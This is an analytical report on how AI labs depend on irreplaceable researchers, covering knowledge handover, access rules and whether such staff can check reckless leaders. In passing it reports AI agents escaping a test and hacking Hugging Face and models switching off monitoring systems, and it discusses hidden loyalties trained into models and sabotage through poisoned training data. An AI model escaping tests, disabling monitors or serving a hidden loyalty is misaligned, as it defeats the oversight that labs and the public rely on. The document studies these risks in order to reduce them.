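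When Avelino and colleagues asked open-source developers what would soften the loss of a project's main authors, documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions. An active community had 15, automated tests and readable code had 10 each, and shared permissions had only 4. These answers are mostly opinions, but Homebrew Cask, a tool for installing Mac applications, had actually lost its only key author. One of its developers credited the handover to thorough documentation and to colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules.

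A written procedure suits know-how that somebody could put into words but hasn't. For a failing training run, it would list the symptoms, the checks to make in order, the commands to use and the signs that the repair has worked. Experts leave things out, as the laser builders did, so a colleague who has never done the job should try the procedure on an old run while the author watches silently and notes what to add.

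A decision log records why a team made its choices. Each entry gives the date, the question, the options, the evidence, the choice and what would change the decision. Suppose a team drops a data source because it is full of duplicates. A successor who reads the entry won't spend a month testing the source again, and will know to reconsider it if someone removes the duplicates. The team has to write the entry when it makes the decision, before it forgets the options it rejected.

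Shadowing means watching an expert at work. A newcomer can see which graph the expert opens first and whom the expert calls, without having to know what to ask. Shadowing is a good way to pick up relational knowledge, but people who have only watched someone diagnose a fault may not be able to diagnose one themselves.

In paired work, the learner does the task and the expert corrects mistakes as they happen, which shows the expert what the learner has misunderstood. This suits know-how that takes practice, and perhaps some know-how that nobody can put into words. One of the Glasgow physicists learned to measure sapphire this way. Failures in the largest training runs are too rare to provide much practice, but a lab could save the records of past failures, remove the diagnoses and have trainees work through each one beside the person who solved it.

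Rotation moves people into one another's jobs for weeks or months, where they have to make decisions and also absorb the team's shared habits, which Collins would call collective knowledge. *Internal Routine and Controls*, part of the bank examiners' manual of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, recommends rotation for training and for keeping a bank running. It advises auditors and senior officers to plan the moves without announcing them, so that nobody has time to hide an error. An AI lab could hardly move its training lead without warning in the middle of a run, and each rotation gives more people access to secret training recipes.

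All of these methods depend on the expert's cooperation, and an expert whose pay depends on being hard to replace may teach slowly.

### Two weeks away from the job

Compulsory leave passes on little know-how, but it shows whether the other methods have worked. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) advises banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. These employees can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its records, especially in trading and wire transfers. During the absence, the bank should cut off their remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions and give their daily work to somebody else. The absence has to last long enough for pending transactions to clear. Managers may make exceptions, but they should document each one and tell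 the internal auditors.

The rule exposes fraud because most embezzlers have to be at work constantly to hide the theft. Suppose a clerk has stolen from one customer's account and covers the gap every week with money from another. When the clerk is away, nobody makes the next transfer, and the colleague who takes the customer's call sees that money is missing. The Federal Reserve circulated the guidance in December 1996, after illegal activity had caused large trading losses. The guidance relies on supervisors' judgement and gives no figures for how many frauds these absences have revealed. The FDIC warns that most or all of the benefit disappears if nobody takes over the absent person's duties.

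When Terry Childs left his manager a sealed envelope of passwords, San Francisco could have tested it by having a colleague run the network from it for two weeks. The city would have learned whether the passwords worked and who else could do the job.

An AI lab could suspend its training lead's credentials for two weeks, give the job to a deputy and record each point where the deputy got stuck. Leave between training runs carries little risk but doesn't test whether anyone else can rescue a failing run, while leave during the largest run could be very expensive if the deputy fails. Leave during a medium-sized run is a reasonable compromise. The lab could also let the deputy send the lead questions through a third person who writes them all down, although that breaks the bank rule against taking instructions from the absent employee.

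A two-week absence would catch only some kinds of sabotage. It might expose a researcher who secretly edits an automated grader's results every night, but not one who added harmful text to the training data months earlier, because that requires no further action.

### Scoring whose knowledge to pass on first

Teaching takes up experts' time, so a lab has to decide whose knowledge to pass on first. Nuclear plants face the same choice as their older staff retire. Slides from the 2006 *School of Nuclear Knowledge Management*, a course at the ICTP physics institute in Italy, present a three-step method from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Managers identify the workers whose departure would cause the largest and most imminent loss of knowledge, decide how to capture what they know, and then monitor the results.

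The slides include the scoring used by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. Ed Boyles, who spent 26 years there, spoke on the method at the school, and Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues (2009), in *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations*, returned to the subject in a journal article. The formula is:

total = retirement factor × position risk factor

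The retirement factor depends on how soon the worker is due to retire. A worker due to retire in the sixth financial year or later scores 1, the lowest score. Managers set the position risk factor according to how hard the person would be to replace. In ICTP's slides, a 5 is only for cases where the worker has critical and unique knowledge that could significantly affect safety or reliability, the knowledge is undocumented and takes three to five years of training and experience to acquire, and no replacement is ready. Another set of ICTP slides reproduces a TVA scorecard from February 2006, in which totals of 20 to 25 are high priority.

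Ines, an invented training lead, is the only person who can diagnose failures in her lab's largest runs, and her notes are sparse. She might not score a 5 on a literal reading of the TVA scale, because few training methods at an AI lab stay current for three to five years. She scores a 5 if the lab instead compares the months a successor would need with how often it starts a major run.

| How the lab scores Ines | Position | Departure | Total |
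|---|---|---|---|
| By her retirement date | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| By her chance of resigning | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| By her chance of resigning, after a deputy has learned most of the job | 3 | 4 | 12 |

An employee whose retirement is decades away gets a total of 5 under the original method, so the lab does nothing. But most of her shares vest in four months, and two close colleagues have just left to start a company. If the lab scored her chance of resigning instead, it would give her 4 out of 5, and her total of 20 would make her a high priority. Training a deputy would lower the total to 12, even though she would be as likely to leave as before.

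Multiplying the scores can hide a serious weakness. An irreplaceable person who seems certain to stay scores only 5 but could still fall ill, so a lab should look at everyone with a 5 for position, whatever their total. The scores don't measure access, so a lab also needs to work out its access bus factor.

The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) updates the method, adding a skills map of the whole organisation and employee self-assessments. These could help where a manager doesn't know what a specialist does. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, South Africa's state power company, also scores position and attrition, so the approach has lasted. The IAEA says the method has proved useful at several plants, but it is judging its own advice.

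### How many people should have access

Training successors gives more people valuable knowledge, but security advice for AI labs is to reduce the number of people with access to it. How much these aims conflict depends on what each person can do alone.

Suppose that in a given year, each person with access to a critical system has a 1% chance of misusing it and a 20% chance of leaving, and that these events are all independent. The work stalls if too few people remain to operate the system.

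| Who has access | Chance of misuse | Chance that work stalls |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 20% |
| Two people, both needed | 0.01% | 36% |
| Three people, any two needed | 0.03% | 10% |
| Five people, each able to act alone | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| Five people, any two needed | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Suppose each of five people independently has a 20% chance of leaving and a 1% chance of misusing their access. If each can act alone, the work stalls only if all five leave, which has a chance of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But one bad actor is enough for misuse, so the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If any two of the five have to act together, misuse takes two bad actors, and its chance falls to about 0.1%. The work then stalls only if at least four people leave, which has a chance of about 0.7%. Both risks are much lower than with one person.

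The protection comes from combining the two-person rule with spare approvers, since a lab with only two stalls whenever either leaves. Keeping five approvers is harder than it looks from the table, because on average one leaves each year and the lab has to keep training replacements.

The independence assumption makes the two-person rule look safer than it is. The FDIC notes that if everyone guards their key, only collusion can defeat joint custody, its term for a system that needs two keys or two halves of a password. If a bad actor has a 10% chance of persuading a colleague to help, the chance of misuse rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. If careless approvers instead accept half of the requests they see without checking them, it rises to about 2.5%, more than with one person acting alone.

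Group departures similarly raise the chance of a stall. If there is a 5% chance each year that at least four of the five leave together to found a company, the chance of a stall rises from 0.7% to about 5.6%. A lab can reduce this risk by choosing the five from different teams.

A two-person rule, like any approval system, also can't stop one person from leaving with what they know. The chance that someone who knows the recipe leaves in a given year, perhaps for a rival, is 20% with one expert and 67% with five.

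A lab can still limit the damage by teaching more people than it gives access to. A deputy can learn from old runs and smaller models without permission to open the current weights. The lab can prepare an account for the deputy that stays closed until two other people approve its use. The lab would also need to test that the account opens, and compulsory leave is a convenient time to do so.

### Language models that write down what experts do

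Procedures and logs depend on experts explaining themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could work out a method from what experts do. They used 700 real maths-tutoring conversations with children in grades one to five. Each ended in a mistake by the pupil and came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write out how the experts think. They compared this with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had produced by interviewing four expert tutors.

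In one test, GPT-4o used the guides to respond to pupils' mistakes in 122 conversations it had not seen. Its replies scored about 0.25 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale with the guide it had worked out from other conversations than with the interview guide. In another test, 456 people who had never tutored maths each responded to five mistakes. Most of these people first studied one of several guides. Those with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview guide and close to zero with the guide from the conversations.

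Most of that improvement was in how caring the replies sounded. The model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies did so. The two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness in either test. When GPT-4o used general tutoring tips from two university websites, its replies did about as well overall as with the model's guide, but they were less useful. The usefulness result matters most to an AI lab because debugging a training run depends on being right.

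Language models also did most of the scoring. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample and broadly agreed with GPT-4o (correlation 0.71). Repeating the first test with newer Anthropic models gave similar results, but the guides written by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, didn't help. The experiment covered one subject and measured learning only over a short session.

GPT-4o's guides gave unstable results when based on one to three example conversations, but consistently beat the experts' own replies when based on many more. A lab has thousands of code changes from each researcher but perhaps only a handful of failures at the largest scale. A model would therefore have the fewest examples to learn from where a lab is most likely to depend on one person.

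Observing an expert also misses part of their reasoning. A log may show that a researcher restarted a run after a sudden rise in error, but not the five earlier rises they looked at and decided to ignore. Weber and Taneja (2026) concede in *The Digital Apprentice* that many different methods could explain any finite set of observations. Their company's system tries to learn a professional's way of working from records and corrections. Its average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 out of 1 once it had structured material about the professional's method, but this was a pilot of 40 to 60 prompts, scored by another language model and not tested for statistical significance.

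A different approach is to record reasoning as people work. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a prototype in which each employee's AI assistant stores decisions and the reasons behind them, and can answer questions from a colleague's assistant. Someone struggling with a login system could get the reasoning of a colleague who had solved the same problem three months earlier, without interrupting them. Sundaresan says that such records approach only relational tacit knowledge, and leaves measuring any benefit to later work.

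Where a lab keeps these records affects its key-person dependence. In Sundaresan's design, they stay in each employee's own store, and nobody can use them without that employee's consent. He suspects that a central store would discourage people from sharing, although the evidence he cites on monitoring at work is mixed. The drawback of personal stores is that employees could withdraw consent when they resign. A central store would remain available after they left, but a thief who copied it would get many people's know-how at once.

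### Whether AI makes experts easier to replace

AI already does much of the work that some labs would otherwise depend on people for. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

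In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The companies made these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work Claude led. A share of merged code also doesn't show who understands the code, and neither does a bus factor based on code history.

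The figures fit two opposite predictions about key people. One is that individual researchers will become easier to replace as agents write the code, keep the records and repeat earlier work. A successor could ask an agent why the data pipeline has a certain filter, and the agent could run the pipeline while the successor learns it. The lab can also copy agents, and they don't resign. They should help most with knowledge of the lab's own software, which newcomers otherwise take months to learn.

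The opposite prediction is that the few people who direct the agents will become harder to replace. Suppose that one researcher's judgement raises the share of experiments that succeed from 10% to 15%. That judgement adds one success a month if the team runs 20 experiments, and 20 if agents let the team run 400. The lab would then lose 20 times as many successful experiments if the researcher left, even though their skill had not changed.

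Agents could weaken that effect as well. A team that runs 400 experiments a month can soon check whether the researcher's judgement is better than everyone else's, and it collects many examples of that judgement for a colleague or a model to imitate. If computing power is plentiful, the lab can also try more of the ideas the researcher would have rejected. If it is scarce, however, agents will propose far more experiments than the lab can run, and a person who chooses well becomes more valuable.

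On present evidence, AI will probably reduce dependence on people who write and maintain software sooner than on people who decide what to try. OpenAI's description of its intern, in which people still set the priorities, is consistent with that. Some dependence may also shift to whoever controls the agents. If only one administrator can change the agents' instructions or open their records, the lab depends on that person for access instead of on a few people for know-how.

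### Where the next expert comes from

Agents may also take over the work through which juniors become experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and later becomes an expert of equal skill. The best experts employ several novices each, so their methods spread.

Novices compete to work with the best experts and would accept very low wages for the chance. But wages can't fall below zero, and novices have no savings. They also can't borrow against their future skill, because a lender couldn't seize it. They can therefore offer a top expert only their labour.

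Automation reduces the value of novices' labour. Suppose a top expert with a skill of 10 employs four novices, and machines then take over half of the novices' tasks. The expert keeps two novices, and the other two go to work for someone with a skill of 6. Output rises at once, because machines do the routine tasks better and a less skilled expert can now hire help. But the four novices learn an average skill of 8 instead of 10 and pass the lower skill on, so growth can slow even though every novice still has a job.

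Ide also describes how automation could increase training. If it cuts the time an expert spends supervising each project, the expert can run more projects at once. An expert who needed two novices per project but ran three projects would train six people, more than before. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, because employment has weakened for junior workers in the jobs most exposed to it. He acknowledges that direct evidence on who ends up learning from whom is scarce.

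The model covers a whole economy and assumes that novices learn only by working alongside an expert. Cho and colleagues' result suggests that a guide written by an AI model can sometimes teach them too, at least in a narrow task. Even so, the same mechanism could easily operate inside one lab. If Ines gives her debugging chores to agents instead of two junior researchers, she finishes sooner but nobody learns to replace her. The lab could reserve some of this work for juniors to do with her, even when an agent would be faster.

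### What the methods miss and what they cost

None of these methods can pass on something nobody knows, and perhaps nobody knew about the impurity in Fogbank. Agents that record everything might help, because a successor could search the records after the process fails, but only if those records included the impurity.

Training a successor also passes on what the expert knows at the time, but cannot pass on the ideas the expert would have had later, which seem to be what the star scientists' coauthors lost. A handover cannot replace the people who would have joined a lab to work with a particular researcher, or a team's shared habits if the whole team leaves.

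Training a successor mainly takes up experts' time. Suppose Ines spends one day a week for a year training a deputy. She has a 20% chance of leaving, and her departure would cost the lab $50 million without a trained deputy and $20 million with one. The training is worth 20% of the $30 million difference, or $6 million a year, so it is worthwhile if the two people's lost time costs less than that. Ines's lost days may cost more during a large run, which is when the deputy has most to learn. A manager gives up their time this year and sees a benefit only if Ines leaves, so the training is easy to postpone.

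Writing knowledge down creates a leak risk. A rival who hires one researcher gets what that person remembers, but someone who copies all the lab's procedures, decision logs and agents' records also learns about its past mistakes. A lab can share general lessons with the whole team and require approval from any two of five people to access exact recipes. This takes more effort than keeping one shared folder, and the staff who write the notes have to judge which parts a competitor would want.

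## Whether irreplaceable staff are also a check on leaders

Documentation, successor training and spare approvers make it cheaper for a lab to lose a researcher, and so also cheaper for its leaders to ignore one. The best argument for leaving some key-person dependence alone is that experts who are hard to replace can stop a chief executive from misusing AI. It has four steps:

1. A leader who wants to misuse AI needs skilled people to cooperate.
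2. The leader can't replace some of those people in time.
3. They can refuse, and some of them would.
4. A lab that makes them replaceable therefore removes a safeguard.

### Why a leader needs willing staff

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and some have fallen when enough of those people stopped obeying. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could end this dependence. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army or government later relies on. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems for itself.

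Suppose a chief executive wants the lab's next model to secretly favour him. Today he would probably need one person to write the training examples, another to change the grading and a third to keep the testers from noticing, and any of them could go to the board. If AI agents could do all three jobs, he might not need anyone's help. Labs haven't reached that point, but agents are taking over more of the work, so this check on leaders will weaken even at a lab that never trains replacements for its key staff. Keeping experts irreplaceable on purpose would preserve the check only until AI could do their jobs.

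Fewer irreplaceable staff can check a leader than it seems, because refusing to work puts pressure on a leader only if the leader wants that work done. A leader who means to skip a test for dangerous behaviour in models can manage without the person who knows most about detecting it. A refusal has more force if it comes from someone whose work the leader can't skip, such as a specialist in pretraining.

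The venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings commentary supports the third step by arguing that researchers hear more from critics than executives do, would lose less pride by changing their minds and have less reason to push up the share price regardless of the consequences. He adds that they know the technology well enough to tell which fixes would work, and that they can act faster than legislators. He wants them to organise and use this power.

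He also admits that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, because leaders control the budgets and people who resign in frustration are replaced, often by others with similar ideas. His point about share prices is weaker than it was. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the 2025 contest for talent pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. People with that much in company shares could lose a great deal if a refusal delayed an important model.

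### Refusing, speaking out and leaving

Staff who object to what their lab is doing have three main options. They can refuse a particular task but keep the job. They can speak out to colleagues, the board or the public. Or they can leave, which takes all their skill away from the lab, but they then lose their access, their influence over colleagues and their view of what happens next, and the lab can give the job to somebody more willing.

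The largest collective statement of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of several labs published on 28 July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier labs, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

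The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter therefore doesn't show whether staff can overrule their leaders, because many of the leaders agreed with them.

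The letter attracted support from US congressman Josh Gottheimer, whose office recorded his backing a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, but also that no lab could risk doing so alone. No lab appears to have attributed a later change in its training plans to the letter.

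Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a better test of whether leaving can check leaders, because he had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next decade (BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)).

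Four days after Coxon's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) presents this as a response to a whole summer of safety concerns, including several hacks by OpenAI's agents. Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other concerns. No report suggests that Anthropic's pretraining slowed without Coxon.

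David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned about three weeks later. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He called for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and for new science to ensure that more capable models behave well when nobody is watching. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) sums up his view as a call to run labs like nuclear plants.

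According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it was already working with more outside evaluators and that it paused training when it needed to. It announced no change in response to Robinson. A leader in a hurry could also do without Robinson's work more easily than Coxon's, since a lab can release a model with a thinner safety report. Robinson wrote that resigning from OpenAI had become something of a cliché. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had already left OpenAI and Anthropic publicly in February.

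The best evidence that staff influenced a decision in 2026 involves people who spoke out and stayed. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped shift OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which is how staff's bargaining power would act as a check on leaders.

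OpenAI instead attributes its policy to how fast its own technology is advancing. Executives were also adapting to a public backlash. Even by the employees' account, the decisions they influenced were about politics and donations, and none of those decisions stopped a training run or a release.

Refusals by individuals are the hardest to find. No public report appears to describe a researcher at a frontier lab who stopped a project by declining to work on it, but a refusal would leave no public trace if a manager quietly gave the task to someone else.

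In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI staff then signed a letter urging their employers to resist the same pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The Pentagon could look for another supplier, just as a chief executive can look for another engineer when one refuses.

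Staff with enough power to check a chief executive can also protect one, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped bring Altman back in 2023.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

At the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, in simultaneous meetings. The company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. A week earlier, security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages on the app Signal to disappear (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

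OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. All three deny leaking anything and call the stated reason a pretext. Korbak says nobody gave him any details or put anything in writing. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

Whoever is right, the researchers' importance didn't protect them. Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring how models reason. If OpenAI's account is true, it enforced a security rule against people it would struggle to replace, which counts against premise 5. If the researchers' account is true, managers can dismiss safety experts who annoy them, which counts against the idea that being hard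 to replace makes someone a check on leaders.

### Three hundred people or three

A check on leaders works best when many people can each refuse, but the danger from key people comes from a few who can each act alone. For example, suppose two labs each rely on key staff for $3 billion of work a year. At the first, 300 people each account for $10 million, and none has enough access to complete a sensitive action alone. At the second, three people each account for $1 billion, and all have broad access.

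Suppose the chief executive has a plan that needs all the key staff and is worth $500 million to the lab. Each person decides independently whether to refuse, and the plan goes ahead unless the refusals would cost the lab more than $500 million.

| | 300 people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's loss if one person leaves over a security rule | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Who could sabotage a model alone | Nobody | Any of the three |
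| Chance that someone exposes the plan, if each has a 1% chance of doing so | 95% | 3% |
| Chance that refusals stop the plan, if each has a 50% chance of refusing | Almost 100% | 88% |
| Chance that refusals stop the plan, if each has a 10% chance of refusing | Almost 0% | 27% |

Total dependence is the same at both labs, but its effects are nearly opposite. The first lab can enforce its security rules against any one researcher, and its chief executive would struggle to keep a harmful plan secret. At the second lab, each expert has a billion dollars' worth of leverage over the rules, and the chief executive needs to win over only three people, which is easier if they are friends or fellow founders. A leader planning to misuse AI would look for experts with broad access and a loyal temperament.

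In the last row, where only a tenth of the staff would refuse, the first lab loses about $300 million of work and the plan goes ahead. At the second lab, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three refuses, and a loss of $1 billion is enough to stop the plan. Concentrated dependence can therefore be the better check when few people are willing to object.

People influence each other's decisions, though, which should help the larger group. A researcher who would never refuse alone may join 30 colleagues who already have, as the signatures on the 2023 OpenAI letter suggest.

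### Three experts against a reckless chief executive

Reducing key-person dependence is hardest to defend when the irreplaceable staff are right to oppose their leaders. Suppose a chief executive orders the release of a model that could help people make biological weapons, and the only three experts who can get it ready are also the only people who object. If the lab had instead trained three willing deputies, the release would go ahead. In that case, training successors would have been a mistake, and the argument that irreplaceable staff are a check on leaders would be correct.

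How much the experts achieve depends on what others do with the delay. If it takes six months to find replacements, the board, a regulator or a court has six months to act, and if none of them does, the same release happens half a year late. The experts would probably have to speak out too, since nobody outside the lab can act on a refusal they haven't heard about.

A lab also has to decide whether to train successors before anyone knows how its leader will behave. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the chief executive gives a reckless order, and the three experts would block half of such orders. Their refusals then prevent harm in 1% of years. Suppose also that each expert has a 0.5% yearly chance of misusing their access, and that the experts have used their bargaining power to get the lab to drop a control that would remove 60% of that risk. Without the control, the yearly chance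 of misuse is about 0.9 percentage points higher. If both kinds of harm are equally bad, the benefit and the added risk almost cancel out, and small changes to these invented figures would reverse the result.

The leader whom irreplaceable experts are supposed to restrain usually also decides whether to train their replacements. A reckless chief executive has good reason to train replacements for people who might refuse orders. Even a careful one may do it to protect the lab against resignations, and so leave a workforce that a reckless successor can replace one person at a time. Labs can't rely on irreplaceable staff as a safeguard if the leader can have replacements trained.

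### Keeping the power to refuse

Rules requiring several approvals can stop people from acting alone while preserving their power to block a decision by refusing, but only if the lab carefully chooses how many approvers to have and how many must agree. If any two of five people can approve a release, for example, four must refuse to stop it. The spare approvers who keep work going after a resignation also let a chief executive bypass an approver who objects.

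If the lab requires four of the five instead, any two can block a release, but work stalls more often. If each approver has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, the chance of having too few left rises from about 0.7% to 26%. A lab could accept that risk for rare and dangerous steps, such as releasing a model that has failed a safety test, and keep the lower requirement for routine work. One person should be enough to pause a release, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken release. Someone outside the dispute would then need the power to end the pause, or one researcher could use it to bargain.

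None of this helps if the chief executive can dismiss the approvers and appoint new ones. At least some of them need to answer to the board or an outside body, and the chief executive should need that body's consent to dismiss them. Even then, there is little evidence that approvers will stand up to their own chief executive.

Staff who speak out need protection too. AI employees argued in an earlier open letter, quoted by The Hill, that ordinary whistleblower laws aren't enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. A researcher who objected to a reckless but lawful release could have little protection. Written reasons for every dismissal and a review by someone outside the management chain would have made the October firings easier to judge.

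Promptly removing access that staff no longer need can also protect dissenters. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to it for her work and could not get the IT staff to remove that access afterwards. If so, the leftover permission gave the company a reason, or an excuse, to fire her. A lab that routinely removed such permissions would have less power over staff it wanted to get rid of, and would also face less risk from them.

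Outside evaluators can check a lab's leaders without being able to change its models, and the evidence for this arrangement is better than for most of the others. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI, worked with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face investigation, and KJZZ credits their report with showing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. OpenAI has run a pilot with both organisations, although METR says the company redacted some of the findings it could share.

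Anthropic's agreement leaves out model architectures, which the company considers too likely to leak. The researchers OpenAI fired say they had raised concerns internally about new architectures that could make models harder to understand. Evaluators working under terms like Anthropic's might therefore never hear about architectures, one of the few technical subjects on which staff and leaders are known to have clashed. Evaluators also depend on insiders to tell them where to look. After the firings, Wang said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

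The Brookings commentary suggests a staff representative on the board or a works council, a formal body of employees that advises executives. Either would spread influence over hundreds of people instead of leaving it with the few the lab can't replace. The author argues that companies that share power well can become more competitive, but gives no example of a lab where such a body stopped a dangerous decision. None of the leading American labs appears to have a director elected by its staff.

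If AI agents take over the work of people who might have refused, the agents may need to be able to refuse too. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems not to help anyone seize power, auditing them for hidden loyalties and sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent groups. A chief executive who could retrain the agents without anyone else's approval could remove their refusals, so changes to their training and instructions would need several approvals too. Training agents to refuse is also unreliable so far. The Hans India reports that OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems while carrying out tasks.
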